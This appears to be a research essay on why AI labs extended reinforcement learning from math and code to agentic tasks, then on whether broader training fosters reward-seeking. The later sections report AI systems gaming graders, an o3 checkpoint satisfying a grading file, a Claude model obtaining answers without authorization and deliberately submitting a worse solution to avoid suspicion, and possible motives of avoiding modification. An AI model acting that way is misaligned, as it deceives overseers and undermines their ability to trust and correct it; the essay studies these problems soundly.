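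Estimates of how much RL a lab does also don't show how much of it was for agentic work. SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and more RL compute produced 18 months of progress. If so, RL had become central to OpenAI's models by 2025, but that compute could have gone mostly to agents or mostly to harder math problems.

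Judging by the open-weight reports, agentic work probably takes up a large part of RL at the closed labs too, since those labs released such agents first and pay for environments to train them. The labs have not disclosed whether it uses a third of their RL compute or nine-tenths, or whether and when it overtook math and code.

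## Why did the labs move beyond math and code?

The labs wanted models that could do useful work with tools, and RL on math did little to teach that. By 2024 reasoning models could also finish some long tasks, so RL had successes to reinforce. Growing compute budgets and cheaper task building mattered too, but they better explain why the labs kept adding new kinds of tasks than why they started.

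The closed labs have said little about their reasons. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on open-weight models, along with a few interviews and some arithmetic.

### Does training on math improve tool use?

Labs would have little reason to build simulated shops and spreadsheets for training if RL on math made a model better at everything. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far training in one area carries over to others. They used GRPO to train five copies each of two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each copy practiced one area: math, science, contest programming, following precise instructions, or using workplace tools. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt. The researchers then tested every copy in all five areas, averaging results over 32 answers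 per question.

The table gives the scores of the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent. BFCL is a benchmark of calling software tools correctly.

| Extra training | Math (AIME 2025) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Instructions (IFBench) | Tool use (BFCL v3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 30.3 | 63.9 |
| Math | 52.3 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 30.8 | 63.1 |
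| Science | 50.4 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 30.8 | 64.2 |
| Programming | 47.2 | 57.7 | 63.7 | 30.7 | 64.9 |
| Instructions | 48.9 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Tool use | 47.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 72.2 |

Math training helped with science almost as much as science training did, but it left tool use roughly unchanged. Training on tools raised the tool-use score by more than 8 points. Training on instructions lowered it by nearly 10, so training one skill can damage another.

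The 3-point gain in math is weak evidence by itself. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and when the researchers repeated the tool-use run with a training method that used fewer resources, the math score was 50.9 instead of 47.4. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are clearer. Math training raised its AIME 2025 score from 19.0 to 39.2, while its tool-use score barely changed, from 58.6 to 58.2.

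Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in what the tasks require. Math, science and contest programming all reward careful reasoning. Using tools also requires a model to keep track of a system that changes as it acts, and following instructions requires it to notice and obey every constraint.

The researchers found the same grouping in the weights. For each pair of runs, they compared the directions in which training had moved the weights of one middle layer. On their measure, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Math and science scored 0.022 in the smaller model and 0.051 in the larger one. Every pair that included instructions or tools scored between -0.0023 and 0.0023. These scores are all small, but two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would score even closer to 0. The measurement confirms that the runs changed the models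 in different ways, but doesn't show why.

These were short runs on small models, so a frontier lab might see more transfer. The next two experiments used models more than 30 times as large.

### Does training on agent tasks carry over?

RL on DeepSeek's synthetic tool-use tasks alone raised scores on three unfamiliar benchmarks, Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. DeepSeek started from a version of V3.2 that had learned from examples but had not yet been trained with RL, and ran it without a chain of thought so that longer reasoning could not explain any gain. V3.2-Exp, which had trained with RL "only in search and code environments," scored no higher on the three benchmarks than the starting model.

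That phrase probably describes only V3.2-Exp's agent tasks, because *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that the model's RL stage included reasoning and human preferences. If so, V3.2-Exp had been trained with RL on math, programming, web research and bug fixing without getting better at these tools. But the comparison was demanding, because the starting model had probably already been trained to imitate examples from DeepSeek's specialist model for general tool use.

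Xiaomi ran RL on coding tasks in about 120,000 environments. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the model also improved at other agent tasks, math, single-turn programming and general reasoning. Xiaomi suggests that agentic training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities."

The teams disagree partly because they mean different things by "code". In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote one program and stopped, so it got no practice acting and then responding to the result. The copies trained on programming gained 1 point in tool use at the smaller model size and lost 0.8 points at the larger one. Xiaomi's model had to explore a project, run code, read the error and try again, which are skills an agent needs for many other jobs.

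Training on agent tasks may also help with math more than training on math helps with agent tasks. Repairing a large program requires long reasoning, so it can exercise a skill that math also uses, while a math problem involves no tool calls. But not every agent task helps with math. The model copies that Wu and colleagues trained on tool use changed by −1.7 and +0.9 points on AIME 2025, perhaps because their tasks required less reasoning than a software repair.

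Xiaomi's result is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's, since both companies trained on real repositories. The results may differ because of the tests. In Tau2Bench, the model acts as a customer service agent for an airline, a shop or a phone company and deals with a simulated customer, and fixing bugs offers little practice at that. Xiaomi also reports no comparison run that used the same compute on math, so further RL of any kind might have produced some of its gains.

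To build the finished model, Xiaomi assembled 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 tasks with general tools, and it trained specialists in each area rather than relying on transfer.

Reasoning seems to help with tools once a model has learned to use them. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on agent tasks both with and without a chain of thought. The finished model scored 38.0% on MCP-Mark with a chain of thought and 26.5% without one. On MCP-Universe, it scored 45.9% with and 38.6% without. So the early work on reasoning also helped agents, even though math problems could not replace practice with tools.

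A lab can also add new kinds of tasks without giving up the old ones. When Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on all five areas together, it scored 45.7 on AIME 2025, 6.5 points higher than the copy trained only on math. It trained on fewer math prompts, about 25,800 compared with 38,400, although the whole run was longer. Its tool-use score was slightly higher than the tool specialist's. The exception was instruction following, where it scored 4.9 points below the specialist on IFBench, because training on the other areas didn't improve this skill and instruction following made up only 19% of the mixture.

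### Useful work as a motive

The most direct account of a closed lab's motives comes from Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led OpenAI's deep research product. They spoke about three weeks after its launch, in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Fulford recalled that "maybe around a year ago" OpenAI was having a lot of success with reasoning models and was focusing on math and science. She and her colleagues thought the same kind of training would let models do longer tasks. Many people's work involves searching for information online and judging which sources to trust, so the team decided to train models to browse, with the same methods "but on more real world tasks."

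Tobin's explanation has more to do with limited transfer. At an earlier startup, he had built agents by writing out the sequence of steps and letting a language model make decisions at certain points. He said the models often chose badly because they had trained on things that only looked similar to those decisions. He called "you get what you optimize for" probably the main lesson of machine learning.

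Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, a summary of a talk Fulford gave, describes the motive a little differently. In this account, the team had already seen training on math, science and coding generalize to other areas, and wondered what would happen if it trained directly on tasks from users' daily lives. It started with browsing partly because an agent that only reads raises fewer safety concerns than one that acts. A language model wrote the summary, so its wording calls for some caution. If the summary is right, OpenAI had seen some transfer but expected direct practice to work better, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

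The summary also quotes Fulford saying that o3 is good at searching because OpenAI trained it with the tools and browsing datasets developed for deep research. OpenAI's launch announcement for o3 is less specific.

According to these recollections, OpenAI was planning to move beyond math in early 2024, about a year before the interview and several months before it released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model. Tobin rejoined OpenAI around August 2024, about six months before the interview, and chose deep research from among several agent projects. The date of the first RL training on browsing is less certain, because the team began with a demonstration that prompted existing models without training them.

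DeepSeek said it moved beyond math and code to catch up with closed models. In December 2025, it wrote that open models showed "a marked lag" in how well they generalized and followed instructions as agents, and it built its synthetic tasks to close that gap. By September 2026, demand for agents was also affecting the design of its models. Agents read far more text than they write, so DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to use 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

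Labs also use their own models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that AI companies are trying especially hard to make models good at AI research. In a suitable task, a model might train a small network on eight graphics processors and be scored on how well the network performs. Greenblatt presumes that companies already use such tasks but doesn't name one that does.

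Demand explains the labs' choice of tasks well. Bug fixing and spreadsheet work have paying users, while the ciphers and number puzzles in R1's training data have few. Demand explains the timing less well, because companies would have paid for a reliable office agent in 2017 too.

### Models that sometimes succeed

The timing depended on what models could already do. Tobin cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of learning from raw data to a cake, imitation to the frosting and RL to the cherries on top. He said that when he and others worked on RL in 2015 and 2016, they were trying to add the cherries before they had the cake. OpenAI's web agents of 2017 had the same problem. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* attributed search and other tool use to models that could plan and stay coherent for longer.

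DeepSeek faced a small version of this problem with V3.2. It had examples of reasoning without tools and examples of tool use without reasoning, but needed a model that could do both in one attempt. It instructed the model to run Python up to 20 times during its reasoning. The model didn't do this reliably, but it was "occasionally able to generate the desired trajectories," which was enough to start RL.

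Even then, many tasks were still too hard. V3.2-Exp solved 12% of DeepSeek's synthetic test tasks at the first attempt and only 26% within four attempts. If its chance had been 12% on every task, it would have solved about 40% within four attempts. Its successes must have been concentrated in the easier tasks, and it probably had almost no chance on many of the others.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that RL depends heavily on skills a model already has. On the AIME exams, their trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model beat the original by 4.5 to 6.9 points when each had one attempt per problem. With 32 attempts, the models that combined all five areas were no longer measurably better than the original. Training had mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. Larger models and longer runs may behave differently, and the researchers didn't make the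 same measurement for agents. But if agent training works similarly, labs had to wait for models that could occasionally repair a real program before RL could make them do it reliably.

### More compute than useful tasks

As models improved, school competitions also supplied fewer useful training problems, meaning ones that a model solves on some attempts but not others, just as labs were increasing their RL budgets. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 93.1% of AIME 2025, and its reasoning-only variant solved 96.0%.

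Labs still had math to train on. DeepSeek turned to proofs, and Wu and colleagues found 38,131 hard problems for their small models by filtering a public collection. A shortage of suitable exam problems could have led labs only to harder math. Agent tasks also appealed because each used much more compute, so a lab could use a larger compute budget without proportionally more tasks.

The best-known estimate of that compute comes from Mechanize, which sells environments. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, multiplied four numbers:

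500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 uses = $2,400 per task

One attempt at the task costs $7.50, a group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. These figures use the price xAI charged outside customers for Grok 4's output tokens.

The result is a forecast. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that an attempt at a frontier task took about 100,000 tokens, and they reached 500,000 by extending a trend of fivefold growth a year. They took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1's training, although DeepSeek reports 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero. The price customers pay includes the seller's margin, so a lab's own cost may be lower. The table changes these assumptions one at a time and then together. The one-third price is only an illustration.

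| Assumptions | Tokens per attempt | Price per million | Attempts per run | Compute over 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's forecast | 500,000 | $15 | 64 | $2,400 |
| Attempt length in August 2025 | 100,000 | $15 | 64 | $480 |
| R1-Zero's group size | 500,000 | $15 | 16 | $600 |
| One-third of the customer price | 500,000 | $5 | 64 | $800 |
| All three changes | 100,000 | $5 | 16 | $40 |

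The figure could also be too low. Some agents now generate a million tokens in one attempt, and K2-Horizon's developers used 128 attempts for each tool-use task. At $15 per million tokens, that would raise the total to $9,600. The calculation also charges the full output price for text that tools return, which raises the estimate, and leaves out the cost of updating the weights, which lowers it.

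Greenblatt made a lower estimate a few weeks later in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guessed that a long attempt costs $0.10 to $1 and that a lab might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task.

Erdil and colleagues used their figure to argue that labs should pay more for each task, a conclusion that would also benefit anyone selling tasks. They reasoned that compute and good tasks complement each other, so a lab that spends $2,400 training on a task wastes money if it buys a bad task to save on the price. The same reasoning applies when training costs less, but it then justifies a smaller increase in what labs pay for tasks.

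Mechanize predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from generating tasks automatically. DeepSeek instead automated more of the work. A closed lab may have valued Mechanize's approach more highly. In his 2026 conversation with Greenblatt, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel cited a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, though that price could also reflect the value of its staff.

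OpenAI's browsing project began before the roughly tenfold increase in RL compute between o1 and o3, so the need to use more compute probably did not start the shift there. It is a more plausible reason for the later expansion.

### Cheaper tasks and graders

Tasks took a lot of effort to make when the shift began. Tobin called high-quality datasets one of the "hidden keys to success" for deep research, and said Fulford and the rest of the team had worked very hard on them. Making tasks took much less effort after models had learned to install software, write tests and check one another's work. Models trained on the first agent tasks could then build many of the later ones.

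In September 2026 DeepSeek credited "essentially all of the observed gains" in V4.1-Flash's post-training to improvements in the scale, diversity and verifiability of its tasks and environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* concludes that such improvements now bring much larger returns than new algorithms.

The claim leaves out the better base model, whose main network has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash's. Before any post-training, the new base model scored 79.4% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 69.5% for the old one.

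Tasks were not the only part of post-training that changed. DeepSeek's coding scores kept rising as it ran more RL steps, so part of the gain came from additional compute, although a lab can use that compute well only if it has enough good tasks. DeepSeek also reports that merging models from separate runs, an existing technique that does not involve adding environments, further improved performance and efficiency.

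DeepSeek's claim also doesn't separate the effect of scale from the effect of diversity. A lab that built ten times as many bug-fixing tasks would have more data, but not a wider range of it. DeepSeek's experience is good evidence that building tasks had become the most productive use of its developers' time, but weaker evidence that the model improved because the tasks covered more kinds of work rather than because there were more of them.

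### Does teaching each skill separately show weak generalization?

Patel sees the growing list of environments as a bad sign. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he describes a supply chain of companies that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that if models will soon be able to learn on the job as people do, training these skills in advance is pointless. If they won't, artificial general intelligence is not close. He therefore finds it odd to expect human-level AI soon and also be enthusiastic about the current approach to RL.

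One answer is that labs have products to sell now. Training a model to use spreadsheets this year can earn money from millions of users, even if a better learner makes that training obsolete in three years. A lab's purchases of environments are therefore weak evidence of when it expects such a learner to arrive. This explains the apparent inconsistency but doesn't answer Patel's technical doubt, since a model that generalized like a person would need far fewer of these tasks.

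Greenblatt responds to that doubt by suggesting that labs could train a model in many environments where it has to work out an unfamiliar situation with limited resources, and where mistakes are hard to undo. The model would then learn how to learn quickly. At a chip factory, for example, it would not need earlier training in chipmaking, because it could learn the job from the documents and people around it.

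Greenblatt's main example is software. He estimates that a current model can spend an hour with a large, unfamiliar program and understand it about as well as a person would after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. He thinks Claude 3.7 Sonnet or its predecessor would have matched perhaps a day of human work. These estimates are impressions, and labs have trained their agents most heavily on software. Patel replied that very smart people are often ineffective in fields they don't know, and that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thought a quick learner with time to practice and talk to people would do fairly well.

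Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, views the same expansion more favorably and compares it to the broadening of pre-training data. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and were not very useful outside them. Later models learned from a wide sample of the internet and could do many things that nobody had specifically trained them to do. If RL follows the same course, a spreadsheet task would help partly by teaching the model to use spreadsheets, but mainly by adding variety to its training.

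The comparison between RL and pre-training is weakest in how each gets its variety. Developers could broaden pre-training by collecting more text from the internet, which already covered almost every subject. Every RL task needs an environment and a grader, and labs will tend to build the tasks that are easiest to score. A collection of a million tasks might therefore still contain very little negotiation or management. Automatic task building makes the collection cheaper to expand but doesn't remove this bias.

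In the 2026 experiments, training helped models with new examples of the same kind of work, but much less consistently with other kinds. Wu and colleagues' tool-use copies improved on a benchmark from a different source, as DeepSeek's V3.2 had earlier after training on synthetic tasks. Training on math improved performance in science but not in tool use. In *Gym-Anything*, which used imitation training, a model tested on unfamiliar software improved only about a quarter as much as one trained on all the software.

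None of this refutes Amodei's comparison. Training in five areas may correspond to the narrow early stage of pre-training, when models also generalized poorly. A proper test would train separate models on 5, 50 and 500 kinds of tasks, using the same compute for each, and then try them all on a kind that none had practiced. Neither Wu and colleagues nor the DeepSeek and Xiaomi reports describe an experiment like that.

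DeepSeek's results for V4.1-Flash give Patel's argument some support. DeepSeek reports that the model matches closed frontier models on standard agent benchmarks but falls behind much larger models on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge. Practice at agentic tasks did not make up for the missing knowledge. But given the size of the models that outperform it, that knowledge might come from larger-scale pre-training as easily as from more environments.

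Greenblatt points to the overall record instead. He finds it hard to name a kind of intellectual work, even one that is difficult to grade, in which models haven't improved a great deal between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. That is a fair observation about AI progress, but it can't show how much of that progress came from RL, because pre-training and model size changed over the same period.

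### Would better environments speed up progress?

Greenblatt argued in September 2025 that a model can depend heavily on its environments even if new environments don't speed up progress. He was replying to people who expected a jump in ability because labs had so far scaled up RL with poor environments. They argued that progress would accelerate once good ones became available.

Greenblatt agreed that better environments would drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, but he thought the existing trend already included such improvements. A steady trend is the combined effect of many advances, each of which can look like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Without new ones, progress would slow. He therefore expected better environments to keep the trend going and thought they were unlikely to push progress above it.

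He also considered the possibility that labs had only just begun to take environments seriously. In that case, he argued, the extra effort would have to come from other work that was probably almost as productive, so the net gain would be smaller than the value of the new work.

The most serious challenge to Greenblatt's view is that models might start building their own environments, with each generation preparing better training for the next. He accepted that this could eventually accelerate progress but expected the effect to grow gradually. He guessed that engineers need a few days to create a good new class of environment. To do the same with little help, a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, and he expected models to reach that level in perhaps three years.

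In DeepSeek's 2026 pipeline, agents built and repaired the coding tasks, which suggests that some of this arrived sooner. But people designed the process, and DeepSeek calls its models' ability to construct tasks "far from perfect." Greenblatt had in mind inventing a new class of environment, which is harder than adding a task to an established pipeline.

By 2026 Greenblatt himself gave AI labor a large role, telling Patel that environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and were using "huge amounts of AI labor" to build them. Patel thought human expertise mattered more, pointing to an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that records how experts work. Greenblatt answered that labs spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data, and that losing the last two doublings of expert data would not make a huge difference. Patel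 replied that something can be a small share of spending and still be essential. Oil accounts for about 1.5% of GDP, he said, but the economy would stop without it.

V4.1-Flash fits parts of both positions. Agents built its coding tasks, as Greenblatt would expect, but drew partly on real work by DeepSeek's employees and partners. Human expertise therefore entered the training without experts writing each task.

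DeepSeek's claim about the source of its gains is compatible with Greenblatt's forecast. DeepSeek contrasts better data with better algorithms, but Greenblatt counts learning how to make better environments as a form of algorithmic progress, since it gets more out of the same money and compute. DeepSeek was also explaining one model's improvement, while Greenblatt was forecasting the speed of the whole field. To test his forecast, researchers would have to measure progress across many models and then work out how much of any acceleration came from environments.

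## Did broader training change what models aim for?

Broader training may have changed what models aim for, but the evidence is indirect. In one OpenAI training run, later versions of the model sided more often with whatever they believed the grader wanted. Those versions had also trained longer and become more capable, so the run can't show whether a wider range of tasks caused the change. The argument that it did rests mainly on mathematical models of how RL spreads a behavior.

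### Pleasing the grader and cheating it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a program used during training, a test before release or a monitor that watches the released model.

Reward hacking is different because the term describes a model's actions, whatever the model was thinking about (Meinke, 2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*). The table adapts Meinke's four cases to a programming task that a model could cheat on by hard-coding the answers the tests expect.

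| | Reasons about the grader | Does not reason about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | Concludes that hard-coding will score higher, and does it | Hard-codes out of habit |
| Solves the task properly | Expects a grader to catch hard-coding, so avoids it | Just solves the task |

The model in the lower left cell is a reward-seeker that earns full marks without cheating. Better graders won't expose it, because it behaves well whenever it expects a competent grader. Højmark and colleagues worry about what it would do when its work is graded poorly or not at all. It could also pass safety tests only because it had worked out what they reward.

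### How an unrewarded habit spreads

RL can make a behavior more common even if no grader scores it, provided the behavior turns up more often in high-scoring attempts. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that is visible in the model's output,

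change in the trait's average level = covariance of w and s

where s measures how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and w is the attempt's probability after a training step divided by its probability before.

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts include a guess about what the grader checks, and one training step makes those attempts 1.2 times as likely on average. The share with a guess rises from 20% to 24%, and the other attempts become 0.95 times as likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. This calculation is the same whether the guessing caused the high scores or merely accompanied them.

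Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included an answer that "another person" had suggested, and only correct answers earned a reward. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, so in some runs following it often earned the reward. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change in how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model. But w is known only after the step, so the equation can explain a change but not predict it.

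### Why variety could favor reward-seeking

The variety of training environments affects which habits a model practices most. In a hypothetical example, a lab divides a fixed total of 20 blocks of training evenly among its environments. Each environment has a narrow trick that works only there, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. At the start, the model works out what the grader rewards once for every 100 times it uses the narrow trick. Each block of training in an environment doubles how often the model uses that environment's trick. Working out what the grader rewards is harder to learn, so it becomes twice as common only every two blocks, but blocks in any environment count.

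| Environments | Doublings of each narrow trick | Doublings of working out the grader's wishes | Uses of the general strategy per 100 uses of the trick, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 64 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 256 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 512 |

With a single environment, the narrow trick easily beats the general strategy. When the same amount of training is spread over ten environments, each trick gets only two blocks of practice and the general strategy overtakes it.

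Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) formalizes this kind of reasoning. Apollo evaluates AI models for safety, and the paper has coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The framework predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Tests on actual RL runs support its account of how traits spread, but they don't establish how much varied training contributed to the behavior of any released model.

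The argument depends on practice in one environment carrying over to others. If a model had to learn separately what graders reward in spreadsheets, code and web searches, each lesson would apply only to that kind of task. One reader of *Physics of RL*, a post with a toy model of the same question, concluded that reward-seeking is the "path of least resistance" if it transfers to new environments more readily than a model can learn the skills specific to each one.

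The strategy also has to appear in some attempts before RL can reinforce it. The invented example hides this problem by letting even a rare strategy double at a steady rate. A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more realistic:

gain per batch = c × π × Ā

π is the share of attempts that show a behavior, Ā is the average advantage of those attempts, and c is a constant for the training method. The gain is in the logarithm of the behavior's weight. If attempts with the behavior always beat the others by the same margin, the odds of seeing it change in proportion to π(1 − π). That product is 0.25 for a behavior in half of all attempts and about 0.01 for one in 1% of them, so the rarer behavior initially spreads about 25 times more slowly.

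Beam's developers compared such predictions with the outcomes of 318 training runs. A behavior's starting frequency and its advantage together were a better predictor of how it changed during training than its starting frequency alone. Much of the outcome of RL therefore depends on the model that training starts from. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer."

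In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it is at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. The model's rules are the post's own assumptions, and the post offers the result as a hypothesis about real training.

### Honest work is a general strategy too

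Like reward-seeking, trying to do what the user asked works in every environment. Readers of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic and careful reasoning do too. Training on varied environments should therefore favor all of these over narrow tricks. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over the others only where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wanted.

Suppose a model that tries to do the job earns the reward on 60% of attempts. A reward-seeker also earns it 60% of the time when the grader is sound, but 90% of the time when the grader has an exploitable fault. The table shows the average reward for each model.

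| Share of tasks with an exploitable grader | Does the job | Seeks reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 60.3% | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 60% | 61.5% | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 69.0% | 9.0 points |

This makes the quality of the added tasks at least as important as their number. The labs' expansion probably lowered that quality. A math answer key gives a model little to learn about its grader, but a rubric grader may overrate long answers or claims of success. Agents can also inspect the environment they work in. Højmark and colleagues describe an o3 checkpoint that found a grading file in its sandbox and added irrelevant code to satisfy it.

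### What changed during o3's training

A reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' wishes behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what models believed.

Researchers took checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from one o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One set implied, for example, that the grader preferred one way of writing a loop and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If both copies followed the grader, each would write code in the style its documents implied the grader preferred.

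If the researchers had put the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognized that it was being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between user and grader as a test and wrote the code in the users' style.

Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did across 14 programming evaluations and three features of coding style, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just more easily influenced by the documents.

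In a second, higher-stakes test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded task completion while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
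|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents. Documents describing the grader as rewarding completion therefore had little effect on that rate, and the large effect came from documents describing it as rewarding honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, possibly because they all drew attention to honesty. The difference in rates between the two sets is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

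Someone reading only the model's reasoning would have missed some of this. In separate tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 line mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

These results come from unreleased checkpoints of a single run. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools as well as to reason, but the comparison does not vary the mix of training tasks, so it does not show whether a longer run on math alone would have produced the same trend.

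*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, is the one attempt to repeat the test on another model. It tested Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the trend seen in o3. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3. Either way, the result is in tension with Meinke's view, stated days later, that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

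Models at other companies have shown signs of reward-seeking, though. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check, and that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. The Mythos model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also reports that agents exploited flaws in their sandboxes.

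### What models learn from cheating

In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about possible ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more likely to misbehave in situations unrelated to the cheating. Højmark and colleagues interpret this kind of result as a model learning to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

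Their own test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supports the same conclusion. They compared the original model with versions that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. On average, the reward-hacking versions shifted their behavior by 86 percentage points toward what they believed the grader would reward. The original shifted by 33 points, even though nobody had deliberately trained it to cheat.

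Both studies made cheating unusually easy to learn, so they show what cheating can lead to but not how often ordinary training has this effect. They also weaken the idea that training must be broad to change what a model aims for, since Anthropic's model changed after training on one kind of work, programming, with graders it could fool.

Anthropic found that if the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model could learn to cheat with much less effect on its other behavior. This technique is known as inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy and cite later work in which unwanted behavior still spread.

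### The case for variety

Training on varied tasks discourages the kind of cheating that developers noticed first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of returning the exact values that tests expected earns no reward when the task is to write a research report or book a hotel. In the invented example, each narrow trick doubled only once when the training was divided among 20 environments.

Developers also check tasks for exploits much more carefully than they did in early 2025. Alibaba blocked the downloads that let its agents find published fixes, and DeepSeek has inspector agents read attempts and look for ways to cheat. If such checks reduced exploitable tasks from 5% to 1%, the reward-seeker's advantage in the earlier table would fall from 1.5 points to 0.3. Beam's developers report that changes to the reward reduced misbehavior about as much as their formula predicted.

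Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed for Epoch AI thought models hacked rewards less often than they had a year earlier. This is encouraging, but it only covers cheating that somebody noticed. A model that seeks reward and expects to be caught would also cheat less as graders improved. The reported decline could therefore mean that models have stopped trying to please their graders, or that they have become better at pleasing them.

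The best argument for varied training is that good habits can spread as bad ones do. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used RL to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education. The training also improved behavior outside those situations, for example by reducing reward hacking. Anthropic's study also found that more varied safety training limited the harm from learning to cheat.

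Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training is enough to correct reward-seeking. Developers usually correct a bad habit by adding situations in which it scores worse than the behavior they want. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader scores well in the new situations too, so training doesn't penalize its reward-seeking. This objection is strong when the model knows it is being graded and predicts well, but weaker when the model seeks reward only on some kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with context.

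The label "reward-seeking" may also be too narrow. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions behind reward-seeking make several other motives equally plausible, all tied to whatever gets a model's behavior selected. A model might please its grader because it values the score or because it is trying to avoid being changed. The o3 test would give the same result for both, but a model trying to avoid being changed would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect it.

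### An experiment that could separate the causes

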